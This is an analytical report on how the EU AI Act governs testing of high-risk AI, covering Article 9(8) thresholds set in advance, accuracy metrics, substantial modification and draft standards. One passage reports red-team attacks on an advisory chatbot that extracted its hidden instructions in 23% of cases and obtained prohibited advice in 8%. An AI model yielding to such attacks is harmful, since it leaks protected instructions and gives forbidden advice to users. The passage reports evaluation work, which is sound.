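*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Act's demands on high-risk systems into 11 requirements and 48 more specific ones, and matches these with 66 ways of checking them. One is a calibration check, which tests whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A provider with this check on a list would have caught the fault in the old model.

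Checks can be sorted by type and by target. A control examines how an organisation works, for instance whether it keeps versions of its documents. A test measures what the system does. The target can be the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. A provider can use this classification to spot imbalances, such as documentation that has many controls but hardly any tests of the final product.

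The list calls for test evidence in the technical documentation that an assessor can trace to the legal requirements, the risks and the system's purpose. In the recruitment example, the documentation should therefore link the 91% for older applicants to a named risk, that the tool overlooks older people, and to the rule that the provider applied.

Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to a system that the Swedish lorry maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks. They say its documentation should include evidence of its detection rate, speed under heavy traffic, performance on noisy data and calibration, among other things. Speed matters as well as accuracy because a slow detector might raise the alarm after an attack has done its damage. The case study does not report how well the system performed.

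The emotion recognition study shows a weakness in the mapping. Several of the mapping's "tests" check only whether somebody has carried out a test, such as an exercise in which people attack the system to find its weak points, so an assessor could mark these as done without looking at the result. The mapping also deliberately contains no pass marks, because its makers want it to fit any technology and sector. It can help a provider notice that a test is missing, but whoever sets the pass mark has to decide whether 92% is good enough.

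### After release

The test results in the documentation describe one version of the system on one set of data, and both will change. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, so that the provider can judge whether the system still complies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* page, the data may come from deployers or other sources.

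This is difficult for a recruitment tool because an employer soon finds out if the tool has put forward someone unsuitable, but rarely learns anything more about the people it rejected. Everyday use therefore doesn't supply the detection rate, on which the provider based its whole case. To keep that figure up to date, the provider would have to arrange for recruiters to read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's result, and it should commit to this in the monitoring plan.

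A system's performance can also change when nobody has modified it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the regulation think tank CERRE, describes a hospital where one AI system rates each patient's risk before surgery and a second uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the maker of the first system recalibrates it, the second may start to miss patients who need help, because its maker tested it with the old ratings. Article 72 requires providers to analyse such interactions where relevant.

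When the provider plans to change the system, it can describe the change in advance under point 2(f), along with the expected performance and the measures that will keep the system compliant. In the recruitment example, the provider might plan to retrain the tool each year on the latest applications. A useful entry would specify the new data, the test that follows each retraining, the rule for passing, and what happens if the tool fails, such as keeping the old version in service. Point 2(g) requires signed test reports for these changes too, and AESIA expects the provider to compare the results from before and after each change.

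A provider can avoid a new conformity assessment by planning changes in advance. Only a substantial modification requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A vague promise to "improve the model from time to time" should not be enough, since point 2(f) requires a detailed description.

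CERRE discusses a case similar to the recruitment example. A retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. Unless the first assessment covered these changes, they are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider of the modified system.

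Other changes in the case are harder to classify. The HR department might use a vendor-supplied setting to lower the score that applicants need for the shortlist. The code stays the same, but the decision threshold changes, so the vendor's test results no longer describe the tool as the retailer runs it. A vendor could prevent much of this uncertainty by testing the tool at several settings and stating in the instructions which range the results cover.

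Retraining on newer applications can make the tool more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others, and a newer version of the underlying language model can change accuracy for everyone. CERRE wants routine updates to remain outside the rules on substantial modification, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and they would benefit from that reading. The argument still has some force, because a provider that fears a new assessment may leave a known fault in place. But it is difficult to tell a routine update from one that makes the tool worse for some applicants, and the provider needs test results for each group from before and after the update to do so. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes count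 as substantial modifications.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment. A provider could easily mistake such a change for maintenance when its purpose is speed, as in the faster version of AESIA's promotion system. The provider's best protection is test results showing that the faster version makes the same recommendations as the old one.

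When a change to a product requires a new assessment, the Commission's Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules, lets the manufacturer keep the tests and documents for anything the change did not affect. For example, a provider that replaces the language model inside its recruitment tool would have to measure the detection rate again for every group, but could keep its earlier tests of the component that reads PDF files.

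## Does the AI Act require thresholds to be set before testing?

Article 9 of the AI Act covers risk management. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the second sentence of Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The 2026 amendment left the whole article unchanged. Suppose a provider replaces the language model in its recruitment tool, measures the detection rate again and finds that it no longer meets the old pass mark. Whether the provider may lower the pass mark and sell the tool anyway depends mainly on that sentence in Article 9(8).

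Article 9 most naturally means that a provider must set its thresholds before it sees the results of any test it relies on. But it doesn't specify exactly when, so a provider could argue that it only has to state its thresholds before the sale. No court appears to have decided between these readings. Article 9 does not apply to any system until December 2027, so no provider can have breached it yet.

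### What the provider must define

In the English version, "prior defined" comes directly before "metrics", so a provider could claim that only the metrics, not the thresholds, must be set before testing. The German version has the same word order, with "vorab festgelegter" ("fixed in advance") before the word for metrics. The French version puts "préalablement définis" ("defined beforehand") after the word for thresholds, so the phrase almost certainly covers the thresholds, though it may not cover the metrics.

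All official language versions of an EU law have equal authority, so nobody can rely on the English word order alone. Where versions conflict, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets the provision in light of its purpose and context. That would not be necessary here, because "prior defined" can cover both nouns in all three languages, while the reading that exempts thresholds does not fit the French.

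Article 3 does not define "probabilistic threshold", so the term's meaning is harder to establish. Reading it as the decision threshold fits badly with the word "against", because a provider tests a tool at a decision threshold, such as 0.70, and then compares the result with some other figure to see whether the tool is good enough. Engineers might still think of the decision threshold first, since many models express an applicant's score as a probability. On that reading, the provider would have to fix the tool's setting before the test but could leave the pass mark open.

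The phrase makes more sense as a kind of acceptance threshold. It could mean a simple pass mark for a rate, such as finding at least 90% of qualified applicants, or a pass mark that allows for chance, such as requiring the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 90%. A tool that finds 910 of 1,000 qualified applicants would pass the first test but fail the second, because its confidence interval starts at about 89.2%.

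In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) ask how a provider should allow for this uncertainty when it sets an acceptance threshold. Article 9(8) does not prescribe a method, so the provider may use either rule. But a provider that chooses a rule after seeing the 910 is also choosing whether the tool passes.

Some sensible limits are not probabilistic, such as a requirement that the tool process every CV within two seconds. On a literal reading, such a limit is not covered by the word "probabilistic", but the provider could bring it within the wording by requiring the tool to process 99% of CVs in that time. It would be odd if the duty to set limits in advance depended on that rephrasing, so a careful provider will set both kinds of limit before testing.

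Article 9(8) also requires the metrics and thresholds to be "appropriate to the intended purpose". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They argue that the software must outperform dermatologists if a hospital uses it to replace their yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, but that a lower level of performance may be enough if it only supplements the general population's visits to their family doctors. A provider that changes the purpose must therefore reconsider the threshold. Article 9(8) sets no number for either use and does not specify who judges whether the provider's number is appropriate.

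### Prior to what?

Suppose the provider of a recruitment tool sets a pass mark of 90% in January. In June it tests the finished tool on 1,000 qualified applicants, and the tool finds 880 of them, or 88%. The provider lowers the pass mark to 85%, writes the new figure into the technical documentation and puts the tool on sale in September.

On the strict reading, a provider must fix its thresholds before it sees the results, so this provider cannot use the June test to show that the tool reached a "prior defined" threshold of 85%. On the loose reading, the provider has complied with Article 9(8), because it stated the threshold by the time of the sale and the tool scored above it. The provider could still breach Article 15 if 88% is not an appropriate level of accuracy for a recruitment tool.

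The loose reading, that "prior" means before the sale, makes the word redundant. The first sentence of Article 9(8) already requires providers to test before the sale, so any threshold they test against must exist by then. The word adds something only if it means before the test.

The Act's definition of testing data also supports the strict reading. According to AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an online archive's copy of the law as adopted, testing data serve to "confirm the expected performance" of a system before its sale. A provider can confirm only an expectation that it already had. This argument is limited because expected performance is not the same as a pass mark. A provider might expect 92% and require 90%. Even so, the definition is hard to reconcile with deciding after the test what performance was expected.

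Article 9(6) also requires testing to ensure that the system performs consistently for its purpose and meets the Act's requirements. Testing cannot ensure either if the provider sets the pass mark after testing, below whatever result the system gets. There are also statistical reasons to fix thresholds early, but the legal argument does not depend on them.

Defenders of the loose reading can reply that the legislators specified a moment when they wanted one. Article 13, for example, requires the instructions for use to describe changes that the provider has "pre-determined" at "the moment of the initial conformity assessment". Article 9(8) contains no such phrase. This is a fair point, but it doesn't favour a deadline of before the sale over one of before the test. The first sentence of Article 9(8) requires testing before the sale, and the second doesn't repeat that deadline for the thresholds.

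### From "preliminarily" to "prior"

The loose reading had better support in the Commission's 2021 proposal, where Article 9(7) required testing against "preliminarily defined" metrics and probabilistic thresholds. In English, "preliminarily" can mean either "beforehand" or "provisionally". A provider could have argued that the thresholds were provisional and that it was free to revise them once it knew more, including after a test.

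The final Act uses "prior defined" where the draft had "preliminarily defined", and "prior" refers only to time. If the legislators meant to change the meaning, they removed the best textual support for provisional thresholds. They may only have been tidying the language, in which case "preliminarily" probably meant "beforehand" all along. Neither explanation supports setting a threshold after the test.

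The proposal also contained a paragraph under which test procedures did not need to go beyond what was necessary for the system's intended purpose. The final version replaced it with a paragraph on real-world testing, so a provider can no longer cite an express limit in Article 9 to justify light testing. The general principle of proportionality in EU law still applies, but writing down a pass mark before a test takes very little effort.

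### Repeated cycles and acceptable risk

The best support for flexible thresholds is Article 9(2), which describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that runs throughout a system's life and needs regular review and updating. A provider often learns what matters by testing. For a completely new procedure, there may be no human performance to compare with, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the provider then has to analyse the potential harms and decide whether they are acceptable. It may discover some of those harms only when it runs the system.

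However, the strict reading allows repeated testing, as long as the provider sets the threshold before each round. The provider in the example could decide after June that 90% was unrealistic, record why 85% is enough to protect applicants, and test again against 85%. It would need new applicants for that test, since it already knows that the tool finds 88% of the old ones. The Act does not state this requirement, but without it the provider could rerun the old test against a threshold it knew the tool would meet.

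Article 9 does not expressly bar a provider from revising a threshold, and the duty to review may sometimes require it. Article 9(2) requires providers to evaluate risks that emerge from data gathered after the sale. If those data show that people the tool wrongly rejects rarely get a second chance, the provider may have to set a stricter test threshold for the next version.

Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce risk until the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who judges or by what criteria. Someone has to make that judgement after the protective measures are in place, using all the evidence available. A defender of the loose reading could argue that a threshold set before testing should not override this later, better-informed judgement.

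The Act requires a provider both to judge a system's remaining risk acceptable under Article 9(5) and to test the system against a threshold set in advance under Article 9(8). Suppose a hiring tool finds 92% of qualified applicants, above its pass mark of 90%, but the tests also show that it rejects nearly everyone who has taken a career break. The provider could not call that risk acceptable just because the tool passed. Likewise, judging the risk acceptable does not excuse the provider from testing against a prior threshold.

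In its guide on risk management, AESIA (2025) shows that a provider can also set the limit for residual risk in advance. It advises providers to start by expressing their risk appetite, the level of risk they are willing to accept, as a number. Each risk's score is its probability (1 to 3) multiplied by its impact (1 to 5). In the example of the promotion system, the risk of employees' personal data leaking scores 3 × 4 = 12, above the provider's limit of 4, so the provider adds access controls that reduce the score to 4.

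The guide describes this score as below the limit, but it equals the limit. A provider should therefore write down the exact rule as well as the number. With a score of 4, the provider may stop if the rule is "no more than 4", but has more work to do if the rule is "less than 4". AESIA acknowledges that the scores themselves are qualitative and subjective, so a limit set early restrains the provider only if the provider doesn't adjust the scores to fit.

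### Which tests the duty covers

Article 9(8) refers to "testing" without distinguishing between kinds of test. A literal reading goes too far, because it would require a provider to set thresholds before every trial run, including those in the first weeks of development. Under Article 9(6), one purpose of testing is to find out which protective measures a system needs, and a team looking for unknown failures can't set a threshold for a failure it hasn't discovered.

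The strict reading works better if it covers only the tests that a provider uses as evidence of compliance. Developers could then explore freely, as long as they set the thresholds before running the test they rely on to show that the system is good enough. The phrase "as appropriate" in Article 9(8) somewhat supports this limit, although it concerns when providers test rather than how.

Article 2(8) also supports the limit. It exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a system is placed on the market or put into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. This exemption is consistent with Article 9(8), which covers testing before the sale, if the duty takes effect when the provider sells the system. On that reading, a company that tests a prototype carelessly and then abandons it has not breached Article 9, but a company that sells the system must be able to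 show that its testing met Article 9(8). An authority will therefore usually be reviewing choices the provider made months earlier.

### What officials and commentators make of it

Official guidance favours setting thresholds early but doesn't settle whether the Act requires it. AESIA's guide, which isn't binding, advises providers to plan tests during the design stage and carry them out during implementation. It also advises them to design the tests around metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, which they can do only if the thresholds exist before the test. But its paraphrase of Article 9(8) leaves out the word "prior", and its section on testing has no rule for changing a threshold after seeing the results.

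The European Commission's short summary above its online text of Article 9 mentions testing for compliance and performance but not thresholds. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which could give more detailed advice but would not bind the Court of Justice. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the 2026 amendment, this requirement remains, and the guidelines must now also cover the duties of deployers.

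Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a typical evaluation as four choices, in which the provider selects the metrics, balances them, decides how to measure them and then sets the acceptance threshold. They put the threshold last because it makes sense only in relation to the earlier choices. For example, a provider has to know whether it is setting one threshold or several. This order could encourage providers to leave the threshold until the end, but they can make all four choices on paper before running the test, so the account is compatible with the strict reading. In April 2026, the researchers found no case law, adopted standards or guidelines on what counts as "appropriate" accuracy, the wider requirement that these thresholds help to meet.

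The strict reading, limited to tests that a provider uses as evidence, is therefore the better interpretation. It gives the word "prior" a function, fits the three language versions and allows repeated cycles. The loose reading remains arguable, mainly because the legislators did not specify when thresholds must be set or create a procedure for proving when a provider set them. A cautious provider would follow the strict reading because doing so also satisfies the loose one.

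### The gap in the record

To enforce the strict reading, an authority has to know when the provider set its threshold. Annex IV does not require providers to document that date, and it does not list the threshold as a separate item.

| Information | Where it belongs in the technical documentation |
|---|---|
| Metrics | Points 2(g) and 4, expressly |
| Test reports with their dates | Point 2(g), expressly |
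| Expected accuracy | Point 3, expressly |
| Acceptance thresholds | Point 5, by inference |
| Date on which the provider set the thresholds | No express mention |

The description of the Article 9 risk management system required by point 5 should include the thresholds, because the rule on them is in that article. However, a provider could argue that thresholds are not part of that system, because Article 9(9), on children and other vulnerable groups, refers to the system "as provided for in paragraphs 1 to 7", and the rule on thresholds is in paragraph 8.

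The reference to paragraphs 1 to 7 looks like a numbering mistake rather than a decision to exclude thresholds. The 2021 proposal contained the same reference, but the rule on thresholds was then in paragraph 7. The legislators later inserted a new paragraph 3, which limits the kinds of risk that a provider has to manage. This moved the rule on thresholds to paragraph 8, but the cross-reference stayed the same. Article 9(10) also lets a provider combine everything in paragraphs 1 to 9 with its risk management procedures under other EU laws.

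The inference from point 5 therefore holds, but Article 11 provides a firmer basis. It requires the technical documentation to demonstrate that the system meets all the requirements for high-risk systems, including the Article 9(8) requirement to test against thresholds set in advance. To demonstrate this, a provider must disclose the thresholds and give some evidence of when it set them. The nine points of Annex IV omit the date, but they are only a minimum, so the omission does not excuse a provider from showing it.

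The instructions for use may also contain the threshold. Article 13 requires them to state the level of accuracy "against which" the provider tested the system and the level that users can expect. If those are two separate things, the first is the pass mark. In the example, the employer would then learn that the tool had to reach 85% and that it reached 88%. The wording is unclear, though, because a provider could also read both phrases as referring to the measured result. Article 13 doesn't require a date under either reading.

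AESIA's risk management guide says the documentation should cover the provider's methods, decisions and results. Choosing a threshold is a decision, so the documentation should include it, but the guide does not ask providers to prove the order in which they made their decisions. A provider could therefore choose an 85% threshold the day after the test, and its documentation could still cover every item in Annex IV and follow AESIA's advice without showing this. Only a dated test plan or a tamper-proof version history would prove that the provider set the threshold before testing.

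The Act also does not require providers to register their thresholds publicly or deposit them with anyone before an ordinary test. Article 9(8) requires providers to set thresholds before seeing the results (a form of pre-specification), but not to record them where an outsider can verify the date (preregistration).

### Plans for real-world testing

Testing in real-world conditions comes closer to preregistration. The Act defines it as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. For example, the provider of a recruitment tool might try it on real job applications at a few firms before selling it. Article 9(7) permits such tests but doesn't require them.

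Under Article 60, a provider that tests in this way outside a regulatory sandbox must first submit a plan to the market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test may last up to six months, and the provider may extend it by another six by notifying the authority and explaining why. The provider must report the final outcomes afterwards, so the authority has both the results and a plan submitted before the test, which it would not normally have for a test on past applications.

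An authority can properly compare the results of a real-world test with the test plan only if the plan includes a threshold. AGORA's copy of the Act defines the plan as a document covering the test's objectives, methodology, scope, monitoring, organisation and conduct. The definition does not mention metrics or thresholds. However, "methodology" is broad enough to include them, and Article 9(8) makes no exception for real-world tests, so an authority has good grounds to ask for the threshold before it approves a plan. The Commission must specify the plan's detailed elements in an implementing act, and could make the threshold a standard item.

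A useful plan would also explain how the provider will count people who leave the test. Participants may withdraw at any time without giving a reason, according to AESIA's guide. Suppose 500 qualified applicants agree to take part, 50 of them withdraw, and the tool finds 400 of the remaining 450. The detection rate is 89% if the provider counts only those who stayed, but 80% if it counts everyone who started. If the pass mark is 85%, the choice of calculation determines whether the tool passes, so the provider should make that choice before anyone withdraws.

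The provider must also register the test in an EU database. Under Article 71, only the authorities can see that entry unless the provider agrees to publish it. An approved plan that contained thresholds would therefore amount to preregistration with a trusted third party, but applicants and competitors could not check it.

The 2026 amendment extended these plans to more systems. Article 60 originally covered only Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, it now also covers AI in medical devices and the other products in Section A of Annex I. A new Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests for products in Section B, such as cars and machinery. For these tests, the provider and the authority must agree on a plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. Article 9 does not apply directly to Section B products, but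 the tests are meant to check whether the AI would meet Articles 8 to 15. An authority could therefore insist on thresholds before agreeing to a plan.

Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the EU postponed other rules but not this one. Authorities can therefore ask for thresholds in real-world testing plans more than a year before Article 9 takes effect. But a provider that doesn't want to show an authority its plan can instead test the tool on past applications, which needs no approval.

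## Who decides what result is good enough?

The provider chooses the threshold, although a notified body or a market surveillance authority may later disagree. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it gives no figure. Article 9(8), on its most natural reading, requires the provider to set the threshold before testing, but the provider can do so and still choose a poor one.

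The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which requested the technical standards for the Act, defines "accuracy" as the system's capability to perform its task. The Commission warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is just one of the possible metrics. A provider therefore can't satisfy Article 15 just by reporting a high percentage of correct answers.

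Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the EU's usual approach of leaving technical detail to standards works less well for AI accuracy than for lifts or machinery, because a model's behaviour is statistical and the acceptable error rate depends heavily on how people use it. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the researchers found it unclear whether anyone was developing them.

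### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

The researchers use melanoma software to illustrate their four choices, from selecting metrics to setting the acceptance threshold. They begin with a skin cancer app promoted as 99.8% accurate, and point out that a program that never detects melanoma could score about as well because the disease is rare.

Suppose 100,000 people use such a program and 200 of them have melanoma, a prevalence of 0.2%. A program that always answers "no melanoma" is right about the other 99,800, so its accuracy is 99.8%. The general formula is:

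accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Recall is another name for the detection rate, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom the program correctly clears. The program that always answers "no" has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its accuracy is 1 minus the prevalence. The table compares this program with a hypothetical detector that finds 90% of melanomas and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people.

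| | Always answers "no" | Working detector |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 200 | 0 | 180 |
| Healthy people flagged, out of 99,800 | 0 | 4,990 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
| Precision (share of flagged people who have melanoma) | none flagged | 3.5% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of recall and specificity) | 50% | 92.5% |

A provider that used accuracy to choose between the real app and the program that finds nothing would sell the program that finds nothing. The real app may still be useful, but its 99.8% accuracy doesn't show that it is.

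Precision also depends on the population being screened. If the same detector screens 100,000 high-risk patients, of whom 5% have melanoma, it finds 4,500 cases and flags 4,750 healthy people, so its precision is now 49%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the provider also states the population.

Accuracy also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as an unnecessary appointment. One remedy is to multiply each missed case by a factor, *U*, that expresses how much worse it is than a false alarm. In the first example, the program that always answers "no" then scores 200*U* penalty points and the working detector 20*U* + 4,990, so the detector is better if *U* is above about 28. Few people would dispute a value that high for a possibly fatal cancer, but the choice between two working detectors can depend on whether *U* is 50 or 500. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using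 any such factor is already an ethical position, because it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

A provider with several metrics also has to decide whether to combine them. A popular combination is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A melanoma detector with 90% recall and 50% precision has an F1 score of 64%. A detector with 50% recall and 90% precision has the same score, although it misses half of all melanomas and the first misses a tenth. A variant of the score uses a parameter, β, to give recall more weight. With β set to 2, the scores become 78% and 55%. But the effect of β is not proportional, so it is hard to translate a judgement such as "missed cases matter ten times as much" into a value for β, and even harder for an outsider to work out afterwards what judgement the provider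 made.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider it more transparent to report each metric separately. Annex IV requires separate accuracy figures for particular groups of people, and they suggest that the same reasoning may apply to metrics. The provider must still balance the metrics, because it has to set a threshold for each one, and setting a strict threshold for recall and a lenient one for precision prioritizes recall.

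To measure the metrics, the provider needs test patients who resemble the people the software will assess. A common method is stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of, for example, men and women the same in the training and test data. Stratifying by several characteristics at once is difficult because the groups become small. Dividing 200 melanoma cases by two sexes, four age bands and three skin types gives 24 groups with an average of about eight cases each. A developer may instead match each characteristic separately, but the test set could then have the right share of women and of dark-skinned patients while including hardly any dark-skinned women.

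If some photographs of a patient go into the training data and others into the test data, the software may do well on the test partly because it was trained on images of the same skin. Keeping each patient's photographs in one set gives a better idea of how the software will perform on new patients, but makes it harder to balance image features, such as the type of camera, between the sets.

The provider also has to estimate how uncertain the result is. Developers often use bootstrapping, which draws many new test sets from the existing data and records how much the score varies between them. Bootstrapping can't correct for people who are missing from the data. If the original set contains no patients over 80, the new sets won't either, and the resulting confidence interval may be misleadingly narrow.

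### Ways to justify a threshold

A provider can justify its acceptance threshold by comparing the system with the people or procedure it will replace. Suppose dermatologists find 86% of melanomas on average and the best of them finds 95%. Software that finds 88% beats the average but not the best, so the provider has to say which comparison it is making. It should also compare false alarms, because software that finds slightly more melanomas may flag twice as many healthy people as the dermatologists do.

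Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that a lower level of performance than that of the existing procedure may be appropriate for a tool that only helps decide which patients to see first. They also note an argument for holding software to a higher standard than people in some cases, because its decisions may be harder to contest and it may be biased.

Comparing recruitment software with people works badly if recruiters' past decisions count as the correct answers, because a tool that copied all the recruiters' mistakes would score 100%.

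Another starting point is the state of the art, which Article 8 requires providers to take into account. In its request, the European Commission describes this as technical capability that rests on established findings and is accepted as good practice, not necessarily the latest experimental research. A provider whose detector finds 80% of melanomas would have to explain the difference if established products found 92% in similar patients. But matching the best available product isn't always enough, because even that product may be too unreliable for the intended use.

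A provider can also work backwards from a limit on expected harm. Suppose a health service screens the same 100,000 people, has 3,000 specialist appointments and will accept at most ten missed melanomas. The software must then find at least 190 of the 200 cases, a recall of 95%. That leaves 2,810 appointments for false alarms, so the software can flag no more than 2.8% of healthy people. The working detector meets neither requirement, because it finds only 90% of cases and flags 5% of healthy people.

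With this method, doctors and patients can discuss ten missed cancers, which is easier than discussing an F1 score, but somebody still has to defend the choice of ten. The thresholds also depend on a forecast of how many people will have melanoma. If 300 people turn out to have it, software with 95% recall will miss 15 of them.

None of these methods protects smaller groups unless the provider also sets a minimum for each. Suppose the software finds 188 of 200 melanomas, or 94%, but only seven of the ten in dark-skinned patients. It would pass an overall threshold of 90% but fail a minimum of 85% for each group. With only ten cases, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89% by the Wilson formula, so a provider that sets a minimum for each group also needs to collect enough data on that group.

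The methods can also lead to very different thresholds. In this example, matching the average dermatologist requires 86% recall, while meeting the harm limit requires 95%. A provider that reports only the comparison with dermatologists should explain why it ignored the harm limit.

### A formula for the pass mark

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, try to make such choices explicit by turning the Act's requirements into 43 automated checks for generative AI systems. One of them concerns robustness, which they test by attacking a system, for instance with hidden instructions meant to make it break its rules. The pass rate is the share of attacks it resists, and the rule is:

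required pass rate = max(floor, baseline − tolerated drop)

The baseline is the robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerated drop is the largest decline from that baseline that the provider will accept. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The table shows the rule applied to a system that resists 91% of attacks.

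| Floor | Claimed baseline | Tolerated drop | Required pass rate | Result of 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 3 points | 92% | fail |
| 90% | 92% | 3 points | 90% | pass |
| 90% | 95% | 8 points | 90% | pass |
| 93% | 95% | 3 points | 93% | fail |

The system fails in the first row because the provider claimed 95%. It would have passed if the provider had claimed 92% or tolerated a bigger drop. A provider must therefore meet its own claims but can pass more easily by claiming less, though customers may be less willing to buy a product with a lower stated figure. Only the floor is set outside the provider's own claims and tolerances, and the provider may still have some choice over which benchmark is used to set it.

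The software checks that the measured pass rate is at least the required rate, and that the required rate is at least the floor. The formula never gives a rate below the floor, so the second check is useful only for catching a provider that has entered a lower number by hand.

Test results also vary by chance. If a system truly resists 92% of attacks, a test with 200 attacks has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, which is more than the three-point drop tolerated in the first row. The formula does not account for this, so the provider also needs a rule for handling uncertainty.

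Paul and Nandy tried the checks on a high-risk advisory chatbot. Of 200 attacks, 23% extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% obtained prohibited advice. They report that both results breached the required level, but the case study doesn't give that level or the baseline behind it, and nobody had tested the chatbot against such attacks before. Readers therefore can't repeat the calculation, which is a serious problem for a method meant to make thresholds open to challenge.

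Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the floor and the tolerated drop still depend on expert judgement. Their method adds a record of every input and its source, so an assessor can dispute a particular number. A provider could use the same formula for accuracy but would need a floor that suits the intended purpose. No harmonised standard yet provides one for recruitment software.

### What the Commission asked the standards bodies to write

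The Commission's 2025 request for standards covers ten areas, including risk management and accuracy. All the standards must, where applicable, contain testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" for assessing compliance. The accuracy standards must require providers to select and declare metrics and levels, measure them reliably and validate their effectiveness, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

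The Commission also asks for metrics and "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system where this is justified. The standards bodies could therefore set numerical thresholds for narrow uses, even if they can't set one for all high-risk AI. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to concentrate on procedure, because standards bodies usually avoid difficult ethical questions and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across fields.

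*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, takes a similar position. It accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every system, but says their main job is to ensure that those a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate". The argument would then be about the evidence for a threshold rather than the number itself. A standard that only required a provider to record a reason for its choice would fall short of the brief's aim.

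Under the request, the risk management standard must cover every element of Article 9, including testing against thresholds defined in advance. The request has no separate instruction on when providers must set those thresholds, so the standard is the natural place to define "prior".

### The draft standard on risk management

The draft of that standard, prEN 18228, is dated May 2026. According to CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), it requires providers to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". In the screening example, someone else could check a limit of ten missed melanomas per 100,000 people, but not a limit of "as few as reasonably possible". The standard would push the provider towards a limit that can be checked, but it would not set the number.

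The table of contents lists the policy for setting these criteria under management responsibilities, so a provider's managers could not leave it entirely to the engineers. One clause covers the criteria for individual residual risks, including updates to them, and another covers the criteria for the overall residual risk. Updating a criterion is reasonable when new evidence about harm appears, but a provider could also do it to excuse a bad result. The provider should therefore record why it changed a criterion and which test results it had already seen.

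The draft has a chapter on testing, with a clause on the test plan, which it defines as a detailed description of the test objectives and of "the means and schedule for achieving them". The plan must be a written document in the risk management file. The schedule could help an authority reconstruct the order of events, about which Annex IV requires little information. However, the definition doesn't mention a pass mark, so a provider could state an objective such as "measure the detection rate" without saying what rate would be enough.

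Two annexes cover the evidence for risk acceptability criteria and the criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Both are "informative", which in standards means they offer guidance that users don't have to follow. Providers of recruitment software will probably need the most help with fundamental rights, because there is no obvious measure, comparable to a death rate, for the harm to people who unfairly lose the chance of an interview.

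The draft may still change. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from Germany's national standards body, lists a German consultation period from 11 September to 11 November 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure to speed up the AI standards, under which a draft approved at this stage can skip the usual final vote, with some comments left for the next version. If that happens here, an unclear rule on thresholds could remain in the first edition that providers use.

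### The accuracy standard has a new number

Anyone looking for the accuracy standard can easily find the wrong document. It used to be half of prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", and papers from early 2026 still cite it under that number. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview, listed Part 2 as transparency and had no part on accuracy. One DIN entry still has the old title with a summary about transparency.

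Part 4, prEN 18229-4, now covers accuracy. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the project began on 4 August 2026, and the page lists no draft. Robustness became a separate Part 5, which DIN says began on the same date. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* listing, Part 4 will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. A standard with that scope is unlikely to set an accuracy threshold for melanoma detectors or recruitment tools.

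The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, and the Annex III rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, less than 16 months after work on Part 4 formally began. The bodies can reuse material from the old Part 2, but a provider planning its tests now can't rely on having the standard in time. EN 18286, the published standard on quality management, is not a substitute for it.

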